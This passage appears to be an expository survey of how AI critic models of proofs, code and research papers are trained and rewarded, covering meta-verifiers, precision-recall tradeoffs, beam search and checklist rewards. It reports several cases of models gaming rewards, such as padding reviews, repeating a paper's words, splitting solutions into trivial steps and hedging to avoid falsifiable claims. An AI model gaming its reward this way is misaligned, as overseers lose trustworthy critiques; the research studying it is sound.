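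To test whether rewarding reasons improves a critic, the researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model with and without this part of the reward. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the version rewarded only for verdicts caught 67.3% of the flawed proofs, and the version also rewarded for its reasons caught 72.1%, a difference of at most five proofs. Both versions approved almost the same share of valid proofs (65.5% and 66.1%). The comparison scored only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the second version invented fewer flaws, which is the main reason to reward reasons.

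Comparing critiques with expert notes penalises invented flaws and also missed ones, which Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier can't penalise. But every proof used in training needs its own notes, and a critic can lose reward for finding a real flaw that the expert overlooked. A meta-verifier needs expert scores only for its own training and can then check critiques of new proofs.

### Can a model check its own critiques?

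In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) made training data without experts or answer keys for process reward models, which judge each step of a solution. They had Qwen3-32B criticise eight solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems, and tried two ways of improving its critiques. In "meta-critique", the model checks its own critique for missed errors, false alarms and faulty reasoning, then writes a corrected version. In the voting method, the model writes 16 critiques and the researchers keep one that agrees with the majority.

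They fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter models on each set of critiques. Some learned to give only verdicts, while others also learned to write reasons. The table gives F1 scores for locating the first error on ProcessBench.

| How the training critiques were made | Verdicts only | Reasons and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One critique, unchecked | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Meta-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
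| Vote on the final verdict, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One critique, written with the known answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Meta-critique raised the score by about two points. Voting raised it more but used more computation. Adding meta-critique after a vote made little difference to the first kind of model and lowered the score of the kind that writes reasons. Voting on every step even worked better than showing the model the right answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer biased the model's judgement, so it approved flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in those that didn't.

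The researchers also judged 788 steps themselves without seeing the labels. They agreed with the step-by-step vote on 89% of the steps and with a single critique on 76%. But these figures only measure agreement on verdicts, and the vote only counts verdicts. The researchers choose at random among the critiques whose verdicts match the majority, so the critique they keep can correctly reject a step but give an invented reason. Only meta-critique examines the reasons, and the same model does all of that checking.

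### Does fixing the flaw answer the complaint?

A critique of code can also be tested by editing the code. If a complaint is true, fixing the flaw should make it false, and an unrelated edit should leave it true. In *CIVER*, a paper under review for a 2027 conference, Song, Haque and colleagues (2027) train a small network to score critiques this way.

In the running example, the critique is that the inner lists in `n_lists` are all the same list. After a targeted repair, which replaces the faulty line with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, the critique's score should fall. If a developer instead fixes `reverse_list` or renames a variable, the score should stay the same. The claim that `n_lists` crashes when n is zero is false, so there is nothing to repair. Adding a special case for zero wouldn't change what the function returns, so that claim's score should start low and barely change.

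Two of the training losses express these requirements:

repair loss = max(0, m + score after repair − score before)

unrelated-edit loss = |score after edit − score before|

The margin m is how much a repair should lower the score. If m is 1 and a repair lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.4, the repair loss is 0.4. Another loss keeps the score stable when code is rewritten without changing its behaviour. The network doesn't run the code when it scores a critique, so it can learn what a repair usually looks like without checking that the flaw is gone.

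The main test uses pairs of faulty and repaired programs, and a critique should score higher on the faulty one. CIVER ranked 88% of the pairs correctly in one comparison, against 50% for a version trained only to classify critiques as valid or invalid. But a simple classifier that used the same frozen text representations reached 85%, which makes it hard to credit the interventions with most of the result. (The abstract gives 77% for CIVER.)

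Separating true complaints from false ones in ordinary reviews was much harder. On AACR-Bench, a set of expert-checked code reviews, the method scored a true complaint above a false one with probability 0.60, compared with 0.57 for an untrained reviewer and 0.50 for guessing. False complaints fell from 2.14 to 1.65 per pull request, while the share of true complaints kept was almost unchanged. Song and colleagues note that the method's reliability depends on how well the repairs isolate the claimed defect. They used it to filter critiques and have not tested it as a reward for training a critic.

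Their experiment with a coding agent shows why filtering matters. The agent resolved 61% of 121 software issues without a review, 93% with accurate reviews and 53% with false ones. An invented flaw can therefore be worse than no critique, at least if the agent acts on it.

### Who checks the meta-verifier?

A meta-verifier can also be wrong, and so can any model used to check it. People can end this regress. Shao and colleagues, for example, had experts score analyses to train the meta-verifier. The problem is also less serious if each check is easier than the one before.

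Checking a named flaw should be easier than finding one. To find a flaw in a thirty-step proof, a critic has to examine every step and notice anything missing. A meta-verifier, which checks the flaws a critic names, can often go straight to one step. If the critic claims that 3² + 3 is 13, one line of arithmetic refutes it. Shao and colleagues say that models also need fewer examples to learn meta-verification, but they give no measurements. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends the idea to a critique of a critique of a critique, and reports that the task can keep getting easier at each level.

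In Kong and colleagues' results, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 38.7% of the flawed proofs as a critic, but agreed with experts 96.7% of the time as a meta-verifier. The meta-verification task came with the experts' notes, however, so the model only had to compare two descriptions of an error. This supports using a fairly weak model to check critiques where such notes exist, but is weak evidence of how well it would do without them.

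Some named flaws are also hard to check. Someone who doesn't know why the existence of a shortest curve needs proof may dismiss that objection as a quibble. DeepCritic's false objection about divisibility by 4 apparently went unnoticed before publication. In other cases, it is hard to decide whether the flaw matters. Of the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected in Kong and colleagues' error analysis, it rejected 94 because it was too strict, often about conventional omissions. Confirming that a proof omits a detail is easy, but a meta-verifier must also judge how much detail a proof should contain.

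Checking a claimed flaw loses some of its advantage over finding one when the argument is long. If the claimed flaw is a missing case in a proof, the meta-verifier has to read the whole proof to confirm it. Rahman and colleagues found that a reward model handled long solutions poorly when they used it to train a generator. The generator began to split its solutions into many trivial steps, going from 19 to 39 in one example. As solutions got longer, the reward model marked few steps as wrong.

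The most troublesome case is an error that the critic and the meta-verifier share. Shao and colleagues eventually trained one model to do both jobs. If that model gets the conditions of a theorem wrong, it can invent a flaw based on the error and then confirm it. Repeated checks don't help if they all make the same mistake. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, training collapsed after 150 steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

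*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses mathematically what happens when an automatic checker accepts wrong responses during reinforcement learning. Training rewards these errors just as it rewards correct responses, so the average reward can rise while correctness falls. The paper also establishes limits on how far trainers can detect such errors from the checker's feedback alone. For a critic trained with a meta-verifier, experts would therefore need to score new critiques after training, including ones that the meta-verifier accepted.

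## How do trainers trade missed flaws against invented ones?

Meta-verification can remove some invented flaws, but a critic still has to choose which suspicions to report. Suppose it has five suspicions about a program, with 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 10% chances of being right. If it reports the first two, its critique will contain 1.6 real flaws and 0.4 invented ones on average. If it reports all five, the averages are 2.3 and 2.7. The longer critique misses fewer real flaws, but on average more than three-quarters of the flaws it adds are invented.

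McAleese and colleagues found throughout their work on CriticGPT that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented flaw. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. A critic can reduce both kinds of error only by getting better at telling real flaws from imaginary ones; otherwise, reducing one increases the other.

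### The effect of base rates

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many answers are flawed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and a critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 80 + 90 = 170 alarms, and only 80 of them (47%) are right, even though the critic judges 89% of all answers correctly. The table varies the number of flawed answers and adds a stricter critic.

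| Flawed answers per 1,000 | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Right alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 10% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80% | 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 100 (stricter critic) | 60% | 2% | 60 | 18 | 77% |

A critic tested mostly on faulty answers, such as code with planted bugs, can look much more precise than it will be in ordinary use. Its precision also falls as the generator improves, even if the critic stays the same. The stricter critic raises fewer false alarms but misses 40 flawed answers instead of 20.

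Trainers can also choose which answers people review. McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly. This raised the chance of finding a problem and lowered the rate of invented ones, probably in part because more of the selected answers were flawed.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

CriticGPT's critiques consist of passages quoted from the answer, each followed by a comment, so the number of quotations is a rough count of its claims. Force Sampling Beam Search uses this format to adjust the balance after training:

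1. A program starts the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end-of-text marker from both, along with a last paragraph that quotes nothing, and opens a new quotation. The critic continues each one in four ways, which gives eight longer critiques.
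4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there have been four rounds. The first round produced four critiques and the other three produced eight each, for a total of 28.
5. The program chooses among all 28, including the short ones from early rounds, by the highest total:

total = reward-model score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Two critiques of the running example illustrate the tradeoff. Critique A only points out that the inner lists in `n_lists` are all the same list. Critique B adds that `reverse_list` doesn't reverse anything, which is true, and that `n_lists` crashes when n is zero, which is false. The scores below are made up.

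| | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted passages | 1 | 3 |
| Reward-model score | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Total with a bonus of 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Total with a bonus of 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The small bonus selects A, and the large one selects B, which catches a second bug but also reports one that doesn't exist. A and B tie at a bonus of 0.3. In general, adding a quotation raises the total score if it lowers the reward model's score by less than the bonus. The bonus is the same for true and false comments, so only the reward model's score penalizes invented flaws.

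McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus values, which gave critiques with two, three, four and five quotations on average. Larger bonuses made the critiques more comprehensive but also increased nitpicks and invented flaws. The researchers used the setting that averaged four quotations for their main results. Because the bonus only affects the choice among finished critiques, users can change the balance without retraining the critic.

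Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT cautious, which partly explains why, without the search, it could be less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT. Searching with the same reward model also made ChatGPT more comprehensive, but ChatGPT did not reach CriticGPT's high precision, so choosing among critiques evidently could not replace training the model that writes them.

### Contractors working with the critic

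The researchers also had contractors review code with CriticGPT's critique already filled in on the form. Contractors often kept or deleted its comments, but less often reworded them or added their own. Their finished critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer nitpicks and invented flaws. CriticGPT alone did not combine comprehensiveness and accuracy as well at any bonus setting. Contractors without help made even fewer false claims, but their critiques were much less comprehensive.

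Raters did not clearly value the improvement. Compared with unaided human critiques of naturally occurring bugs, they preferred the joint critiques 60.4% of the time and CriticGPT's own critiques 62.8% of the time. The intervals around these figures overlap.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which point on the curve is best for producing a generator's training data. To find out, they would have to collect data and train a separate generator for each point, which they considered too expensive.

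### A penalty for approving faulty programs

Trainers can also change the balance through the reward. Deng and colleagues compared two versions of Arbiter, their critic of competitive programming solutions, and deducted 0.5 points from one version whenever it approved a faulty program. They call such an approval a false positive because they count "accepted" as the positive verdict. For a critic looking for flaws, it is a missed flaw, so the penalty discourages missed flaws rather than invented ones.

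The table shows results on hard problems, with 210 correct programs and 420 faulty ones. The counts in the last two rows are calculated from the percentages.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that were right (precision) | 77.78% | 80.98% |
| Right programs approved (recall) | 76.67% | 62.86% |
| Faulty programs approved | 46 | 31 |
| Right programs rejected | 49 | 78 |

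The penalty prevented 15 missed flaws but caused 29 more false alarms. With rejection counted as the positive verdict instead, precision fell from 88% to 83% and recall rose from 89% to 93%. On the easier problems, approvals of wrong programs fell from two to none, and rejections of correct ones rose from 10 to 15.

With the penalty, a program must be more likely to be right before approving it is Arbiter's better option. Suppose Arbiter has found no counterexample, and let p be the chance that the program is right. The expected reward for approving is p without the penalty and p − 0.5(1 − p) with it. The expected reward for rejecting with a harmless input is at most 0.25(1 − p). Approving therefore has the higher expected reward when p is above 0.20 without the penalty, but only when p is above 0.43 with it.

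Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final version but don't claim that either setting is best in general. If Arbiter approves a faulty program, the generator stops revising it too soon. If Arbiter rejects a correct program while choosing among several solutions, it may discard the only correct one.

### How precise are current code reviewers?

In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared their code reviewer with those built into Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They used AACR-Bench, which contains 200 pull requests and 1,505 expert-confirmed comments. A model decided whether each generated comment raised the same concern as a confirmed one. The table shows results for three of the six models they tested.

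| Model | Reviewer | Comments | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 889 | 33.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 5,980 | 7.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 465 | 37.8 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 1,200 | 15.9 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 728 | 32.1 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 266 | 27.8 | 4.9 |

With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code found 134 more of the known issues than OpenCodeReview but wrote 5,091 more comments, or 38 for each additional issue. Codex did worse than OpenCodeReview on both measures, so reviewers don't differ only in how they trade missed flaws against invented ones.

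OpenCodeReview chooses files by fixed rules, limits the reviewer to a small set of tools and filters the finished comments. The filter checks each comment against only the changed code and deletes it only if that code contradicts it. Li and colleagues credit the filter for much of the precision, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of the rules and tools.

Which reviewer is better depends on how much recall matters. The F1 score weights precision and recall equally, and a more general version has an adjustable weight β:

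F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

In an Fβ score, a β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision. With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview scores 0.25 and Claude Code scores 0.12 when β is 1. Their scores are 0.22 and 0.18 when β is 2. When β is 3, Claude Code is slightly ahead, with 0.22 to OpenCodeReview's 0.21.

The amount of precision gained for a given loss of recall can vary widely between models. In an earlier experiment, *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with only the changed code and a description, then as agents that could explore the whole codebase. The agents wrote far fewer comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%, but its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%. GPT-5.2's recall fell even more, from 47.1% to 3.0%, and its precision rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%.

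Unlike these benchmark scores, figures from live use measure how developers respond to reviews. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), which studied public projects that use CodeRabbit, reports that developers accepted 36.4% of its reviews, by changing code or opening an issue, and rejected 56.3%. It also found that they rejected 35.8% of the reviews about functional defects as invalid. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a higher figure from the company Beko, where 73.8% of automated comments were resolved, but points out that closing a discussion doesn't prove that anyone fixed the flaw. None of these rates measures recall, because nobody has a list of the flaws the reviewer missed.

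### Real flaws that count as false alarms

Measured precision also depends on how complete the list of known flaws is. Only 391 of AACR-Bench's 1,505 confirmed comments came from the original human reviewers. Six models generated the other 1,114, and engineers checked them. If only the human comments counted as correct, a critic that reported exactly those 1,505 issues would have a precision of 26%.

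The longer list is probably incomplete too. In CodeReviewBench, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated searches of the same 50 pull requests kept turning up real issues that earlier ones had missed. Their list also lacked 41 groups of concerns that at least three tools had raised, although several tools can share a mistake. Li and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AACR-Bench, acknowledge that a useful comment counts as false if it matches nothing on the list. Their precision figures are therefore likely to be too low.

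Planted flaws have the same problem. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a model inserted 150 errors into 30 texts and programs, and any other real error a reviewer reported counted as a false positive. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) avoids a misleading figure by reporting only recall, the share of known flaws that reviewers found. But recall alone rewards a reviewer for writing as many comments as possible.

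When trainers use an incomplete list of flaws as a reward, they also teach the critic not to mention the kinds of flaws people tend to overlook, where its help would be most valuable.

### Why OpenAI favoured precision

Trębacz and colleagues wanted developers at OpenAI to keep using their code reviewer, which is part of Codex. They argue that people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, however good it is technically. They therefore accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, and they describe the value of a comment as:

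value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Here P is a probability. The value is positive only if:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 5. If the bug would waste an hour if missed, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 23% chance of being right (15/65). For a security flaw that would waste ten hours, 2.5% is enough. A nitpick, such as a typo that would waste 5 minutes, isn't worth mentioning even if the critic is certain, because checking the comment takes 10.

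Checking can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk about the project, Trębacz recalls several comments that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed that the reviewer was right. If checking takes an hour, the bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting only if the critic is certain it is real.

Developers can tell a model that reviews code to report only the most critical and certain problems, or to report as many as possible, but such instructions mostly trade missed problems for false alarms. When GPT-5 saw only the changed code, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving the reviewer access to the codebase, letting it run code and training it specifically for code review reduced both kinds of error. Giving it more computation mainly reduced false alarms, because it already found many of the known serious problems with little computation.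 That test covered only problems that people had already identified, so it couldn't show whether the reviewer's new findings were right.

The finished reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

Trębacz and colleagues reverse the priority for the automatic checks they use as rewards when training models to write code. These checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms, since no person has to read each one. They can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks. But a model trained against an oversensitive check may learn to write overly cautious code. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat checking code for training rewards and reviewing it in deployment as separate tasks.

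### Which balance suits which reader?

A hurried person has little time to check comments, and a few useless ones may make them ignore the rest. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied review agents on GitHub. In 60.2% of the rejected pull requests that only agents had reviewed, no more than 30% of the feedback was useful. Rejected pull requests may not be typical, but the paper reasonably recommends limiting such agents to narrow checks, such as security checks. Developers also adapt AI reviewers to their own work. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 55% of developers said they gave these reviewers instructions specific to their team or codebase.

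A hurried reader may also look only at the verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on plausible but wrong fixes. At high effort, the Haiku model accepted 28 of them, although 16 of those reviews named the defect. A stricter rule for turning comments into verdicts could have caught some of those 16 without any new comments.

People may assume that anything a short critique doesn't flag is correct. In the base-rate example, 20 of the 830 answers the first critic leaves unflagged are flawed (2.4%), compared with 40 of 922 (4.3%) for the stricter critic. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

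An expert with enough time can use a longer list, because deleting a false comment is often easier than finding a flaw that nobody has mentioned. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT were fairly good at deleting false comments. They rarely added comments of their own, so the final critique was likely to omit any flaw the critic had missed. This is another reason to favour recall for such readers. But Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written and didn't maintain.

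For a model that revises its answer, the right balance depends on how much harm a needless revision does. Deng and colleagues had two generators revise programs eight times without any feedback. Programs that already had full marks stayed as they were. On the easier problems in this test, Qwen3.6-35B's average score fell from 69.5 to 52.4, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 73.8 to 88.1. A false alarm is therefore more dangerous for Qwen, which tends to damage programs that partly work. But when Deng and colleagues submitted all eight revisions and counted the best one, Qwen's score rose to 93.6. If tests can pick out the best version, a false alarm wastes little more than the computation for another attempt, and the critic can report more flaws that it is unsure about. Without such tests, a bad revision may replace a better answer, as happened to Song and colleagues' coding agent, which resolved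 fewer issues with false reviews than with none.

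## What can reward a critic of research and arguments without an answer key?

A critic of code or maths can learn from tests and known answers, but few flaws in research are so easy to confirm. Suppose a paper reports that a new method classifies 84% of images correctly, compared with 81% for an older baseline. According to the appendix, the researchers tried 50 settings for their own method and ran the baseline once with its default settings. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across settings, the best of 50 will typically beat the average by about 3.4 points, so tuning alone could explain the whole gap.

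If a paper compares its method with a poorly tuned baseline, a good critique would point this out. But no test suite would confirm the complaint, and experts might disagree about how much it matters. We would find out only if someone tuned the baseline properly, perhaps years later.

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts disagree. Three experts assessed 226 points from reviews of seven machine-learning papers. A point counted as good if its premises were correct and it cast at least moderate doubt on a main claim. The average correlation between two experts' labels was 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This limits any reward based on one expert's opinion. If the experts' mistakes were independent, even a critic that was always right would have a correlation of only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.60) with a single expert.

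### Matching human reviews

Conferences such as ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publish their reviews, so agreement with human reviewers is a cheap reward. OpenReviewer and DeepReviewer, two earlier critics, learned by imitating example reviews. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, added reinforcement learning with two equally weighted parts. One part depends mainly on the critic's rating of the paper:

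rating reward = exp(−(average human rating − critic's rating)² / 2σ²)

The parameter σ determines how quickly the reward falls. If σ is 1, a rating that is one point off gets 0.61, and a rating that is two points off gets 0.14. The other part is 1 if a judge model prefers the critic's review to a reference review, and 0 if it doesn't.

On 472 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, the rank correlation between the critic's ratings and the human averages rose from 0.34 after fine-tuning to 0.63 after reinforcement learning. But when Zeng and colleagues removed the judge and rewarded only ratings and formatting, another model scored the reviews no higher than those written after fine-tuning. A critic can also earn reward for its ratings by guessing a common score, since many papers average between 5 and 6. A critic that skipped the fine-tuning stage gave most papers about a 6.

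*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) rewards a critic for features of its review. The reward combines the shares of sentences that contain criticism, suggestions, examples and so on with METEOR, which here measures word overlap between the review and the paper. In one version, the weights were chosen to predict which of two reviews people preferred, and word overlap received 8.67 of the 9 available points. Repeating the paper's words therefore earns far more than criticising it. In the version with equal weights, a false criticism earns as much as a true one. The trained critics earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews, but they had been trained on this reward, so their higher scores are little evidence that their criticisms are right.

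Human reviews may also be a poor standard. Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 23,215 review points on 989 ICLR submissions. Their percentages imply that about 12% of the points from human reviewers were both sound and substantive, compared with 52% of those from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 may favour points from a closely related model, although it agreed with three experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

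### Errors that authors have admitted

Retracted, corrected and withdrawn papers contain flaws that are almost certainly real. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used them to build SPOT, a test with 91 errors in 83 papers. They collected complaints from withdrawal notices and PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, and kept only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one.

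Newer models do better, at least on mathematical errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 29 errors in SPOT that concern equations or proofs in maths and computer science. The model found 16 of them (55%) in a single pass. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into segments and has the same model examine each closely, found 26 (90%).

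Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with o3's 21%, but that 21% covers every type of error and comes from a stricter grader. o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs within four attempts. The newer model may also have read about these errors during training, since the withdrawals and corrections are public.

The 90% figure doesn't measure false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues illustrate why these matter. If a model reports ten issues per pass and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, someone has to check about 100 issues for each critical error it finds. Two conferences offered the tool to authors before submission. Over 90% of the authors who answered a survey found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other considered it mostly or entirely factual.

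Admitted errors are too rare to be the main reward for a critic. Son and colleagues started with over 27,000 complaints that pointed to a specific part of a paper and ended with 83 papers, partly because they wanted only recent ones. The errors are also unrepresentative, so a critic trained on them would learn to look for the kinds of errors that authors admit. Of the 91 errors in those papers, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures, and only two concern the set-up of an experiment.

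### Errors planted in papers

Trainers could reward a critic for the share of planted errors it finds, and they can plant as many as they need. OpenAI's contractors did this kind of planting with bugs in code. In *FLAWS* (2025), language models inserted errors that undermine a key claim in a paper, producing 713 paper-error pairs. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) maps a paper's content as a graph, then uses the graph to generate errors and grade their severity.

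Detection rates vary widely between tests. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 41% of errors planted in astrophysics papers, but only 9% of the citation errors. Three of the stronger systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. In *ProReviewer* (2026), a trained critic with 8 billion parameters found 27% of 115 planted errors, compared with 21% for an untrained system that used a 397-billion-parameter model. Some of the errors counted as missed were in the trained critic's working log but not in its review. Saunders and colleagues measured a similar gap between discrimination and critique. Rewarding the critic for errors named in the final review would address this problem.

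*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a manual check of 40 planted errors, which found that 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors. A critic rewarded for finding planted errors would lose reward for correctly ignoring those two.

Other planted flaws are too easy to detect. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 approved 77% of 100 sound research proposals, but only 1% after researchers had planted severe flaws in them. Yet it was too lenient towards proposals with subtler flaws that nobody had planted. A critic could earn nearly the maximum reward on severe planted flaws and still miss most of the flaws that matter in practice.

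Planted errors also don't measure precision. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test with 100 planted errors, points out that measuring it would require experts to check every issue a critic reports. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this for the 316 issues its checker reported in 60 published papers. To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in their own papers. Checking issues by hand is practical for a test, but not for the many thousands of critiques a critic writes during reinforcement learning.

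### Checklists drawn from a reference

A checklist lets trainers reward a critic for covering specific points. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sphinx*, use checklists to train a critic of pull requests. A language model reads a description of a change that developers have already merged and writes its own version of the code. It then compares this version with the merged code and turns the differences into review comments and a checklist. If only the merged code handles a missing password, for example, one item would be that the review should mention this case. The reward is:

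reward = length factor × share of checklist items that the review addresses

Without the length factor, long reviews would have an advantage, because each extra comment is another chance to address a checklist item and false comments don't lower the score. Suppose the checklist has four items. A review with three comments that addresses two of the items scores 0.5. A review with 20 comments that addresses three scores 0.75, even if the other 17 comments are wrong.

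The length factor stays at 1 up to a set multiple of the reference length. For longer reviews, it falls slowly at first and then faster, until it reaches a minimum. A factor of 0.6 would reduce the long review's reward to 0.45, below the short review's.

Fine-tuning raised the checklist score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 22.5 to 24.1, and reinforcement learning raised it to 25.7. Without the length factor, the score was almost the same (25.4), but word overlap with the reference reviews (BLEU) fell from 11.5 to 3.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overly long reviews that match checklist items only superficially.

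The penalty applies only to length, so the critic can still invent a flaw without penalty if it describes it briefly. The checklist can also be wrong, because two programmers can solve the same problem in different ways, and a difference between the model's code and the merged code isn't necessarily a flaw in either.

*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to research papers, with a separate rubric (a list of weighted criteria) for each weakness. It pairs reviewers' complaints with the authors' replies, which often show how to fix the problem. GPT-5.4 turns each pair into a reference critique with suggestions. It then writes a rubric from the references and several attempts by the fine-tuned critic, so that the rubric also covers the critic's typical failures. A critique that breaks any of the rubric's strict rules gets no reward.

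The table gives GPT-5.4's overall scores for the critic's claims about weaknesses.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 59.4 |
| Reward from one rubric for all papers | 60.7 |
| Reward from a judge without a rubric | 65.1 |
| Reward from a rubric for each weakness | 69.3 |

Specific rubrics helped most, while a general rubric was worse than using no rubric. GPT-5.4 wrote the references and rubrics, judged the critiques in training and scored the results. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the comparison. In a separate analysis of 175 examples from newer papers, 28% of the critic's outputs contained a technical error. When asked about a weakness that a paper didn't have, the critic claimed to find it in 22% of cases. The data also leaves out flaws that no reply could resolve, such as a method that can't answer the paper's question.

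Rubrics can also make judging easier. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models learn to write research plans, and a frozen copy of the starting model grades the plans. The grader is no more capable than the model was before training, but it has a rubric extracted from a published paper. The same arrangement could reward a critic.

### Rewarding truth, importance and coverage together

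Ryu and colleagues score a review by judging each of its points and comparing the review with a reference list. One model judges whether each point is sound, and another judges whether it is substantive. Precision is the share of points that are both. The second model also compares the review with a list of good points from human and GPT-5.2 reviews, and recall is the share of that list the review covers. The reward is the F1 score of precision and recall. A sound, substantive objection that nobody has raised before still improves precision, whereas a checklist alone would give no credit for it.

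The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on this reward, then removed one part at a time. All figures are percentages, averaged over 100 papers.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Without coverage of the reference list | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Without soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Without substantiveness | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

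Without the soundness judgement, the critic covered as much of the reference list as before, but only 13% of its points were good. It wrote more reliable points without the reference list, but missed nearly everything on it.

Four other ways of training the same model, including rewards for similar wording to the reference points and for winning a comparison with a human review, reached an F1 of at most 23.7%. Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 39.3%. The trained critic's lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points). In a small blind comparison, five of seven experts preferred the trained critic's review to DeepSeek's.

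The reward also changed how the critic writes. After reinforcement learning, 72% of its points contained "can you", usually in a request for evidence, and 42% contained "but it is unclear that". Both phrases were uncommon before training. Points with these phrases were more often sound, perhaps because a request for evidence makes few claims that could be false. Such phrasing may be appropriate caution, but it also lets a critic earn reward without asserting a specific flaw.

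### Can a language model judge whether a complaint is true?

PaperCritic's reward is only as reliable as the models that compute it. When Ryu and colleagues compared candidate judges with GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-35B's judgements had a correlation of 0.60 with GPT-5.4's on whether a point was substantive, but only 0.24 on whether it was sound. Judging how damaging a complaint would be if it were true is apparently much easier than judging whether it is true. A critic could exploit this difference by inventing serious flaws.

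The researchers therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 of GPT-5.4's soundness judgements, which raised its correlation from −0.06 to 0.41. Using the untrained version of this judge to train the critic lowered the critic's F1 from 45.1% to 19.7%, removing most of the benefit of the reward.

Scores also depend on the grading model. Claude Opus 5 covered 73.8% of the reference points when GPT-5.4 was the grader but 54.2% when Gemini 3.8 Flash was, while the trained critic's coverage barely changed (51.4% and 50.3%). The trained critic's lead over Claude in F1 grew from 6 points under GPT-5.4 to 11 under Gemini. Changing the judge during training could alter a critic's reward just as much. One possible safeguard is debate, in which a second model answers the critic's complaint before the judge decides.

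### Checking part of a paper

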